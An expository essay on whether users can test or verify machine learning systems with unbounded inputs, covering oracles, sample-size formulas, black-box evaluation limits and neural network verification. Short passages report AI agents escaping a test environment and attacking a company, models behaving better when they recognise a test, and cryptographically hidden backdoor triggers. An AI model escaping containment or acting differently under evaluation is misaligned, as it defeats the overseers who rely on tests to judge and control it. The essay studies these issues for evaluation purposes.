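# Can End Users Check Machine Learning Systems Whose Inputs Are Unlimited?

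## What a user would have to check, and why the inputs cannot be listed

In machine learning, an automatic procedure derives a program's behaviour from examples, instead of a programmer writing rules. Its most successful products are neural networks, which are very large arithmetic formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the outputs fit the examples. People now use these networks to read medical scans and answer questions in plain language. Most people who depend on a neural network had no part in building it, yet they are often the last ones who can stop a mistake.

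### A physician and a diagnostic model

An emergency physician orders a CT scan of a patient's head. A diagnostic model analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding). Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) work through almost exactly this case in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, and name the risks as a missed finding, a late diagnosis and a needless intervention.

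The physician is an end user, a person who uses a system's outputs but did not build it and normally cannot see its weights or training data. End users may be experts in the task, as she is, but not in the system. The hospital that bought the model and put it into use is the deployer. Evaluation means judging how the system behaves in general, usually before anyone relies on it. Oversight means watching it in use, with the power to reject an output or stop the system. According to Gaube and colleagues, oversight must be explicitly assigned to someone, and that person needs both the understanding to see when to act and the control to do so.

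Opacity hinders both evaluation and oversight. A system is opaque when there is no description of how it computes its outputs that a person can follow and use to predict it. Opacity differs from secrecy, because even if the vendor gave the physician every weight, she would still lack such a description. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, point out that engineers can observe a network's activations, the intermediate numbers on the way to an output, and still not understand what the network is doing.

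She also needs a way to tell whether an output is right. Testers call this a test oracle, and it can be a person, a rule or a reference answer. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines two properties of oracles. A sound oracle accepts only outputs that are right, and a complete one accepts every output that is right. For the scan, a sound oracle would never accept a reading that missed a bleed, and a complete one would never reject a correct reading. Surgery or a later scan may come close to both, but the results arrive too late for tonight's decision. The physician can judge the scan herself at once, but her judgment is neither sound nor complete, which is probably why the hospital bought the model.

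When no rule or reference answer exists, a person has to act as the oracle and judge whether the output is correct. Sometimes only one particular person can do this. *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a program that files a person's email, where only that person can say whether it filed a message properly.

### Counting the inputs

Suppose the physician can also type questions about the patient to a language model. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 100,000 prompts of one token and 100,000 × 100,000 prompts of two. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of clinical notes, the number is

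100,000^1000 = (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000.

Adding all the shorter prompts raises this total by about one part in 100,000. A billion computers, each trying a billion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe, would have tried fewer than 10^36 prompts.

Most of these strings are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too numerous to test. If only ten of the 100,000 tokens could sensibly follow at each point, there would still be 10^1000 sensible prompts. A single CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels, with 4,096 shades of grey, has even more possible forms, about 10^947,000.

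Every language model has a context window, a limit on how much it can take in at once, so its set of possible inputs is finite. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, and the page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of one million. According to the article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, trying every input in a finite set would prove a program correct. But 922,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^4,610,000 prompts, so such a proof is impossible in practice. For a user, then, an input space is unbounded if it is infinite or too large for anyone ever to try in full.

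Even testing every input once might not be enough, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, a difficulty that Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) note in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*. Testers also cannot rely on a shorter list of only the dangerous cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that, for complex tasks, one cannot list every scenario in which a system may fail. Users' patience limits testing too. Based on earlier work on how people test spreadsheets, Groce and colleagues expect an end user to judge perhaps fewer than ten test cases.

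### Why ordinary programs are different

Ordinary programs also have enormous input spaces, so size alone cannot be what sets neural networks apart. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra showed this with a simple operation, multiplication. His university's computer multiplied numbers 27 binary digits long, which allows 2^54 different multiplications. At 2^14 multiplications a second, trying them all would have taken about 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

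People still trust multipliers, and Dijkstra explained why that trust can be justified. If we treat a mechanism as a black box, we can check it only by trying every input. But by studying its internal structure, we can satisfy ourselves that if certain cases work, then "all others must work as well".

Suppose a program's specification sets a drug dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight up to 40 kilograms, and 400 milligrams above that. The code has one branch, at 40 kilograms. A tester who reads the code can sort all possible weights into two groups, try a couple of values in each and a few around the boundary, and check the results against the specification, which serves as the oracle. She can then argue that the results extend to untried weights, because each one passes through the same line of code as a weight she has tried.

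*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) lists the measures of coverage that engineers use to test programs systematically, such as the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have exercised. Full coverage does not prove that a program is free of defects, but coverage measures help testers choose cases. For some conventional systems, engineers can also prove that a program has a stated property, using a mathematical model of its steps.

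Ordinary software can be hard to check too. Dijkstra complained that the reasoning often grows so long that bugs survive it. The physician reads neither the source code of the dosing program nor the weights of the diagnostic model. The difference is that someone else can read the code for her and give her a statement she can use, such as that the dose is right for every weight from 2 to 200 kilograms.

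No one can give the physician such a statement about haemorrhages for a trained network. Kuwajima and colleagues trace the problem to four things that trained models lack: a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness. No one can define a haemorrhage in terms of pixels, so developers use a collection of labelled scans instead of a requirements specification. They train the model on some of the scans and test it on the rest, but how either part relates to a particular hospital's scans is unknown or assumed. There is no design specification because the training procedure, rather than an engineer, set the weights. Interpretability is missing for the reasons already given. The models lack robustness because noise too slight for a person to notice can make an image model give a wrong answer with high confidence. This is a particular problem for the tester's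 method of grouping, because two scans that look identical to the physician may belong to different groups for the network.

Measuring test coverage does not solve the problem either. Groce and colleagues observe that the code of a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories, contains only a small part of its logic. The rest is in numbers derived from the training data, so a test that runs every line of code covers very little of that logic. Testers could count the neurons they have activated, but Sifakis objects that activating neurons is not the same as covering the situations that matter for safety. He also doubts the old engineering practice of testing the worst case and inferring that milder cases will go well. In the simulations he cites, AI drivers that had managed a difficult traffic scenario did not reliably manage an easier version with fewer obstacles.

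Good test results also do not show how the network achieved them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this as a basic limitation of all testing from the outside. A haemorrhage model may respond to blood, or to something that happened to accompany blood in the training scans, such as the make of scanner that emergency departments use. Either kind of model would score equally well until the hospital bought a different scanner.

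The lack of an oracle is a problem older than machine learning. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) links it to the programs that Elaine Weyuker described as "non-testable" in 1982, for which testers have no expected output to compare with the actual one. How serious the problem is depends on the task. A formula can decide whether a speed controller gave the right command. Sifakis argues that correctness for language models generally depends on a person's interpretation, and two evaluators may disagree about whether an answer was fair or appropriate. The diagnostic model falls between these cases, because blood is either present or absent, but telling which takes an expert, who may be wrong.

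### Four tasks

"Can the physician check the model?" runs together several questions that call for different evidence.

A user might want a guarantee that covers all inputs, for instance that a model reading scans will never miss a bleed above a certain size. One missed bleed would refute this claim, but establishing it would take a proof, because a model that has read any number of scans correctly could still miss a bleed on the next one.

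A physician might settle for a failure probability, the chance that the system fails on an input drawn from the operational distribution, which is how often each kind of input occurs where she works. This is a much weaker requirement than correctness on every input. Dijkstra conceded that his multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime. He still demanded that every possible one be right, because programmers reason about variables and need the freedom to ignore particular values. The physician wants to know how often the model will mislead her, so she needs to consider only the scans that her own hospital is likely to produce.

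The drawback is that the resulting failure probability depends on the hospital as well as the model. Suppose the model fails on 1% of ordinary patients and on 10% of those who have had brain surgery. In a hospital where 5% of patients have had such surgery, it fails 1.45% of the time. In a neurosurgical centre where 60% have, it fails 6.4% of the time. Kuwajima and colleagues want developers to write the expected mix of conditions into the requirements. Their example, for a self-driving car, assigns 40% of the test data to fine days, 30% to fine nights, 20% to rainy days and 10% to rainy nights, with a required accuracy for each. Statistical methods determine how many cases an estimate needs.

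A failure probability of 1.45% does not tell the physician whether the model has misread the scan in front of her. To judge that one output, she needs an oracle for this patient within the minutes she has. A false highlight is much easier to check than a missed bleed, because she can look at the highlighted region. A missed bleed has no highlight, so she has to search the whole scan as she would without the model.

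Lastly, the system may get worse. Patients and equipment change, and Kuwajima and colleagues warn that operational data tend to drift from the data on which developers tested the model. An update can have a similar effect, so Groce and colleagues treat a retrained classifier as a new program and assume nothing about whether the old tests still hold. Users need a record of many cases to notice a decline. A physician who reads ten scans a week with a model that errs on 2% of them encounters one error every five weeks on average. If the error rate doubles, she encounters two, provided she learns of the errors at all. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone (in their example, the hospital's clinical safety officers) watches for drift over many cases.

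Evaluation covers guarantees and failure probabilities, while oversight covers judging single outputs and noticing declining performance. A hospital may have an excellent estimate of the failure probability and a physician who never catches an error. Conversely, a user may be able to verify each answer as it comes without knowing the error rate.

### The sceptical argument and the main reply

From the size of the input space and the opacity of the network, a sceptic can build a short argument.

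1. No one can exhaust the inputs. Any programme of testing leaves almost all of them untried.
2. No one can read the inside of the network well enough to predict its outputs on the untried inputs.
3. So the user cannot know what the system will do.
4. So the user's oversight is nominal. She holds the responsibility and lacks the means to prevent harm.

The first three steps restate Dijkstra's dilemma, but without his remedy. He thought that a black box could be checked only by trying every input, which is hopeless, and that the remedy was to look inside. Here, looking inside does not help. The fourth step describes a danger that Gaube and colleagues themselves take seriously, which is that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm but lack the agency to prevent it.

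The main reply is that a useful check may not require testing every input or inspecting the system. Step 3 confuses knowing what the system will do on each input, which nobody can, with knowing how often it errs. A person may know that it errs about once in 70 cases and plan around that. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that a system needs no explanation where errors have no significant consequences, or where long study and validation in real use have given people reason to trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include sorting mail by postal code and avoiding collisions between aircraft.

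Step 4 can also be challenged because it assumes that an overseer must be able to predict the model's output. A physician who could not have predicted an output may still recognise that it is wrong on seeing it. Testers can even expose an error without knowing the right answer. The mirror image of a scan contains as much blood as the original, so a model that reports a haemorrhage in only one of them is wrong about at least one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe this technique, metamorphic testing, as widespread in machine learning, but add that a system may pass every such test and still contain faults.

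Defenders of the reply can also point out that hospitals appoint radiologists on the basis of their examinations and record, without testing them on every possible scan or inspecting their neurons. Sifakis resists this comparison between people and machines. He argues that a short driving test is enough for a human because the examiner can assume a mental model of the world and an understanding of the rules, which carry over to situations outside the test. A machine that passes has shown only that its outputs match a competent driver's under the test conditions. The sceptic can raise the same worry about error rates, which hold only as long as future cases resemble the sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds the less familiar worry that a model may have learned to recognise evaluations and behave differently in them.

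Despite these objections, a physician could recognize an error once it is on the screen. But only experiments can show whether she actually notices a confidently worded wrong answer when she has two minutes to spare.

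## What a finite number of tests can establish

Before buying the haemorrhage model, a hospital can test it on old scans with known diagnoses. How much the hospital can conclude depends on whether it wants to show that the model never fails or only that it rarely does.

### One failure refutes, and no list of passes proves

One missed bleed refutes the claim that the model never misses any, but no finite number of correct readings can prove it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, restate this point of Dijkstra's in mathematical logic. One example is enough to show that some input makes the program fail, provided that anyone can check the example in a finite number of steps, but no example can show that the program never fails, because that claim covers every input.

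Kang and Kim apply the distinction to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The environment had passed its tests, but none of them covered the combination of previously unknown flaws that the agents used to escape.

Each failure that a search finds is conclusive, but when even a clever search finds none, the tester cannot tell whether no failing input exists or the search has not reached one yet. Kang and Kim prove that any computer search that stops after a set number of attempts will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good its guesses are.

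Their proof rests on undecidability, Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt. Strictly, Turing's result applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A network that reads one CT slice performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps on one of finitely many possible slices, so in principle someone could test every slice. Kang and Kim concede that any real machine could also be checked exhaustively in principle, because n bits of memory allow at most 2^n states, but they add that nobody could check so many.

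Somebody can test a very small program on every possible input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, calculated that an ordinary 32-core computer could try all of the roughly 134 million input combinations of a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags within 24 hours. So the obstacle to testing a neural network this way is the number of possible inputs, and undecidability has little to do with it. It may still be possible to prove something about a great many inputs at once.

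### How many clean tests rule out a given failure rate

A hospital that will settle for a low failure probability is in a much better position. Let p be the model's failure probability on the hospital's own scans. Suppose that a tester picks n of those scans at random, each independently of the others, and can tell for certain whether each output is right. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were ε or more, the chance of a clean run would be at most

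(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn).

The tester wants this chance to be no larger than some small number η, such as 0.05. Setting e^(−εn) equal to η and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/η) / ε.

After that many clean tests, she can rule out a failure probability of ε or more with confidence 1 − η. This means that if the failure probability were ε or more, a run this clean would occur at most a fraction η of the time. The confidence level is different from the probability that the model is good, which also depends on what she had reason to believe before testing.

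At 95% confidence, n clean tests rule out failure probabilities above roughly 3/n, since ln 20 is about 3. The exact formula gives slightly lower limits of 14% after 20 clean tests and 1% after 300. After ten, about as many as Groce and colleagues expect an end user to judge, the limit is 26%. A physician who tries a model on ten scans and sees no mistake therefore cannot rule out that it misreads one scan in four.

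| Failure probability to rule out | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

The formula does not depend on the size of the input space. Three hundred random tests support the same conclusion about a program with a million possible inputs as about a language model with 10^5000, just as a pollster needs no larger sample for a large country than for a small one. A tester can therefore learn how often a system fails even though, as the sceptic says, testing leaves almost all inputs untried.

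Demanding a clean run is hard on good models, however. A model that fails on 0.5% of scans, half the permitted 1%, gets through 300 tests without an error only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for a test that tolerates some failures. If p0 is the highest acceptable failure probability and p the one that the tester expects, she needs about

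n = [z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p0(1 − p0))]² / (p0 − p)²

tests, where z₁ and z₂ depend on how often she is willing to reject a good model and to accept a bad one. If she allows 5% for each mistake, both are 1.645, and separating 0.5% from 1% takes about 3,100 tests. Measuring a failure probability of around 2% to within half a percentage point takes about as many. A hospital can manage that from its archive. A physician who reads ten scans a week would need six years.

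### Failures too rare to test for

Safety standards often require far lower failure rates. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reports that aviation targets range from one failure in a thousand hours for the least critical systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. For equipment used only occasionally, a general industrial standard sets targets per use, from one failure in ten to one in 10,000. According to the table above, checking the strictest of these per-use targets takes 30,000 clean tests, which is laborious but possible.

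The strictest aviation target is another matter, as two NASA engineers showed in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, modelled a control program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same probability p. Over t hours it fails at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

They then required a failure probability of 10^-9 over a 10-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of 10^10 hours between failures. Testers can shorten the wait by running several copies at once, and the table gives the expected wait for a single failure.

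| Copies under test | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

An estimate requires at least one failure, and an estimate based on only one would be very poor. Butler and Finelli add that such systems usually cost too much to make more than ten copies.

They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the rate at which repairs improve a program. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, a program receiving ten inputs a second would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last bug to cause a failure.

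The expected test time is shorter for systems that receive inputs less often. If a program receives one input a day in use, and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, it falls to 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli doubted that tests would run so fast, because someone must also decide whether each answer is right. Still, a model that reads a few dozen scans a day is closer to this case than to an aircraft's flight controls, and no one expects it to err only once in a billion scans. Lohn observed in 2020 that the best image classifiers of the time failed more than once in a hundred uses, and a few hundred tests are enough to detect a failure rate that high.

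### Where the calculation breaks down

All these numbers depend on random scans from the place of use, an unchanging model, independent tests and a tester who knows the right answer.

Wiesbrock uses a toy example to show how tests mislead when they do not match real use. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and reports 86%. Photographs of the two animals in Germany would show about four cats for every three dogs, which gives 90.7%. Neither tester made an error, but testing more photographs in the same proportions would only have made each of them surer of the wrong number. Developers' own tests are prone to this mismatch because, as Lohn points out, developers usually set aside test data at random from the collection that supplied the training data. The hospital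 has an advantage because it can test on last month's scans from its own emergency department.

Even a representative sample can hide poor performance on one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway must detect people on the track and may miss at most one in 100 million. Its system misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, although the system misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the requirement allows. Setting the requirement for each group separately solves this, but each group then needs the full number of tests. For example, a hospital that wants to rule out a failure probability of 1% in patients who have had brain surgery needs to test the system on 300 scans of such patients without a failure.

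An update to the model also invalidates the calculation, because p described the old version. Strictly, the count starts again from zero. An assessor can carry over some of the old evidence if she has independent grounds to think that the new version is no worse, and Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, cite methods for doing so. Test results can also mislead when a vendor tries many versions on the same data and keeps the best. A model that fails on 1% of scans passes 300 tests without an error about 5% of the time. Among 100 such models, if their results were independent, around five would have perfect records by luck, and the vendor would choose one of them. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, warns of this and recommends keeping some data unseen for one final test.

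Tests can also be less independent than they look. Three hundred CT slices from ten patients are closer to ten tests than to 300, since whatever makes one slice easy probably makes its neighbours easy. Salako and Zhao studied an assessor who suspects, but is not sure, that her tests are dependent in some such way. Before testing, she is 75% confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000. She wants to know how confident she can be, after a run of tests with no failures, that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. If she assumes the tests are independent, her confidence rises towards certainty as the run gets longer. But if she allows any chance that successes come in clusters, the confidence she can justify rises at first and then falls.

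Software that fails once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly fail at least once in a million independent tests, so a spotless record of that length begins to suggest that something is wrong with the testing. Salako and Zhao mention two possible problems, that the tests are all too easy and that the oracle misses failures. In their calculations for self-driving cars, confidence could grow towards certainty once the record contained a few failures among many successes. A spotless record does not undermine confidence in this way when the assessor has reason to think that the software may contain no faults at all, as she might for a simple reactor shutdown system. Salako and Zhao do not extend this exception to self-driving cars, because the cars' software relies on imperfect machine learning.

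The oracle is often the slowest part of a test. Ashmore's computer could run about a million cases a second on each core when it ran only the program, but only 320 when it also checked the answers against an executable specification. A human expert who needed one minute for each answer would take about 38 working years to check 4.6 million answers.

If users check a model against labelled data, they still need to know whether the labels are right. Seca observes that in machine learning the data serve as the oracle, and that the data are not always right. Suppose that the radiologists who labelled the old scans would notice only half of the model's errors. Then the tests reveal failures at the rate p/2, and 300 clean tests rule out a failure probability of 2% instead of 1%. If the model and the radiologists miss exactly the same faint bleeds, no number of tests will reveal these errors.

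Testers have partial substitutes for an oracle. One is metamorphic testing, such as comparing a model's outputs for a scan and its mirror image. Another, described by Seca, is differential testing, in which testers give the same input to several models and look for disagreements. A disagreement shows testers where to look but not which model is wrong, and sometimes the question is ambiguous. Asked to name the main object in a photograph of a bucket of oranges, one model may answer "bucket" and another "oranges", and both answers are defensible. Differential testing also misses mistakes that all the models share, because the models then agree.

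### How far off an outside test can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the error can become when tests differ from real use. A safe model and an unsafe one can give identical outputs except on certain inputs, which Srivastava calls triggers. A trigger can be as ordinary as snow, one of Srivastava's examples, which may be rare in a self-driving car's test data but present on almost every trip for an owner in a snowy region.

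Let ε be the frequency of triggers in the tests, δ their frequency in use, and m the number of tests. Let L be the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and all others, on a scale from 0 to 1.

1. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the tests contains a trigger.
2. In that case the tester sees the same outputs from both models and cannot tell which one she has.
3. The true risks of the two models in use differ by at least δL, so whatever figure she reports is at least δL/2 away from one of them.
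4. If either model is equally likely, she is that far out at least half the time.

Half of δL/2 is δL/4, so for at least one of the two models the average error is no smaller than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the trigger is a scan of a patient who has had brain surgery, and the unsafe model fails on all such scans and no others. Suppose also that these make up one in 10,000 of the vendor's test scans and half of the scans at a neurosurgical centre. With ε = 0.0001, m = 1,000, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. After 1,000 clean tests, the vendor could truthfully rule out a failure probability above 0.3% on scans like its own, but its estimate of the failure probability at the centre could still be wrong by about 11 percentage points on average.

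How much this should worry a user depends on the assumptions. The bounds assume that the tester sees only outputs and has no access to the inputs that will occur in use, and that the unsafe model gives no sign of its defect outside the trigger. Srivastava chose this model as a worst case and says the bounds do not show that ordinary trained models behave like it. If the centre tests the model on its own scans, ε and δ become equal, and for 1,000 tests the bound falls below 0.0001 whatever their common value. The large error therefore comes from testing on inputs that differ from those in use, and the earlier formula still holds for a tester who samples the inputs the model will actually receive.

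Srivastava also considers an adaptive tester, who may submit any input and choose each one based on earlier answers. Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over the input space, so every query hits it with probability ε whatever the tester chooses. But a trigger scattered this way is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the guaranteed error shrinks to (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.00002 with the same numbers. This result does not show that an adaptive tester would overlook snow or brain surgery, which a sensible person might think to test.

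To show that the tester can still miss a large error, Srivastava has to make the error's trigger depend on a cryptographic key. Whoever supplies the inputs in use has this key, but the tester doesn't. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, no tester with realistic computing power could find the trigger. This is a fair model of sabotage, but a poor one of a vendor who forgot about surgical patients. Srivastava also analyses testers who can inspect the network's internals, and these limits don't apply to them if their instruments are good enough.

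### Models that recognise a test

Language models raise a version of this problem that older software did not, because the absence of a test may itself trigger the failure. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Anthropic reported that this awareness influenced a substantive choice by its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of automated audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, although cheema finds Anthropic's explanation of this measure confusing.

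A model's awareness that it is being tested does not distort an estimate if the model behaves the same way regardless, a property cheema calls "evaluation invariance". Anthropic's published assessment, cheema complains, contains little about how far, or in which direction, the model's awareness of tests changed its behaviour.

A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into an illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative. If the effect is real, a failure rate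 from an obvious test of Fable 5.2 could be several times too low. A deployer can avoid this problem by auditing a random sample of outputs from real use, because there is then no separate test to recognise.

### Getting more out of each test

The sample-size formula counts each test only as a pass or a fail, which ignores how likely a failure was. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a question that received a harmless answer may still have had one chance in a thousand of receiving a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each test question and call it the question's elicitation probability. Even when each question has only one chance in 100,000 of receiving a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer across 100,000 questions is 63%.

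Jones and colleagues forecast how high the worst elicitation probability will be among many more questions than the tester has tried. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the score that one question in n exceeds should increase linearly with the logarithm of n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n.

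They tested this on questions, written by another model, asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. In their experiments on the single worst question, 72% of forecasts across all sizes and models were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true value behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. But under the pass-or-fail formula, 900 clean tests would have shown only that the failure probability was no higher than 0.3%, which is too weak a limit to rule out failures among 90,000 questions.

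Forecasting works because faint signs of a dangerous tendency usually appear even when the model answers safely. Srivastava's unsafe model gives no such signs outside the trigger, so forecasting does not overcome Srivastava's bound. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later questions would resemble earlier ones, and their forecasts never went beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. Few end users could apply the method themselves, because it requires either the model's internal probabilities for its words or hundreds of repeated answers to each question.

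Wiesbrock tries to make tests resemble use by modelling the environment where the system will be used. An engineer first lists the kinds of things that may occur there and their features. For the pet classifier, these might be the animal, its colour and the length of its snout. The engineer then adds how common each feature is and how some features depend on others, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. If three in seven of the photographs show dogs, and a third of dogs are black, then one test photograph in seven should show a black dog. Ideally, the engineer keeps dividing the classes of input until the system is about equally likely to fail on any member of a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly achievable in practice, but argues that a rough model of the frequencies is better than none.

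Testers can use the same model to correct the results of old tests. The tester who photographed 900 cats and 100 dogs can weight her two success rates by the true proportions, (4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%), to get the correct 90.7%. Her figure for dogs still comes from only 100 photographs, so the result is less certain than one from 1,000 photographs in the right proportions.

Wiesbrock's main application is automatic trains, whose surroundings engineers can describe by listing features such as track curves, signals, crossings and weather. A similar list covering everything people might ask a language model would be much harder to make, and whatever it leaves out goes untested.

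## What mathematical proof can establish

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs because it is based on how the program works, not on testing inputs one at a time. Kang and Kim describe the usual method for ordinary programs. An engineer finds a property that holds when the program starts, then shows that every step preserves it and that nothing can go wrong while it holds. She can establish each part from the code because it concerns only one state or one step, and together the parts cover every run, however long.

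Formally verifying a neural network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated region. For example, a proof might show that no slight change in a photograph's brightness alters the label the network gives it. Engineers use programs called verifiers to search for these proofs.

### A proof with two neurons

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

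Consider a toy network that sounds an alarm when a patient's temperature is abnormal. Its input x is the difference from 37 °C, and it has two neurons, a and b, and an output y:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = 2a + 3b

The alarm sounds if y reaches 4. A nurse wants to be sure that it never sounds between 36 and 38 °C (x from −1 to 1). There are infinitely many such temperatures, so the verifier checks the whole range at once.

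1. x lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1.
2. −x also lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1.
3. So y lies between 0 and (2 × 1) + (3 × 1) = 5.

This bound is correct but too loose to rule out an alarm, since 5 is above the alarm threshold. Step 3 allows both neurons to reach 1 together, although no temperature is both above and below 37 °C. The verifier therefore splits the range at zero. For x from 0 to 1, b is zero and y is at most 2. For x from −1 to 0, a is zero and y is at most 3. Both limits are below 4, so the alarm cannot sound anywhere in the range.

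Verifiers can often get tighter bounds, and so avoid some splitting, by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a single number. Between −1 and 1, a is never more than (x + 1)/2 and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. Substituting these into the formula for y gives

y ≤ (x + 1) + 1.5(1 − x) = 2.5 − 0.5x,

which is at most 3. The lines preserve the fact that a and b cannot both be large. In a deeper network, the verifier carries the bounds forward layer by layer. They usually loosen on the way, so it still has to split cases. The best tools combine both techniques, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

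### Why verification is hard, and how far it reaches

Every neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative gives the verifier two cases to consider. Three hundred such neurons give 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Good bounds can settle most of them together, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

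One of the competition's benchmarks shows where the difficulty comes from. Its designer generated 100 logic puzzles and encoded each as a ReLU network. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether some choice of yes or no for up to 100 variables satisfies a list of conditions. One output of the network reaches 1 if the inputs solve the puzzle, and another rises above 0 if any input is neither a clear yes nor a clear no. A verifier that can tell whether any inputs make the first output 1 and the second 0 can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. Four verifiers got all 100 right. The theorem is about the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify.

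Thirteen verifiers took part in the competition in July 2026. Each question consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The table gives its results on five of the benchmarks.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Average time limit | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
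|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Predicting wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Labelling small photographs (transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Labelling small photographs (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Labelling large photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 18 | 0 |

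Each of the 18 proofs in the last row covers only slight changes to one photograph, and none applies to a new photograph. Some questions involve a single pixel, while others involve all 150,528 colour values in the image.

Transformers matter more for users of language models, which have the same basic design. The benchmark's transformers have only two or three layers because the design is difficult to verify. The benchmark also excludes questions that a simple method could already answer, so 123 out of 200 understates what verifiers can do with networks of that size. Even so, the largest language models have millions of times as many parameters.

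Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that one image classifier trained this way labelled 84% of its test photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, a verifier could also prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a classifier of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding figures were 57% and 35%.

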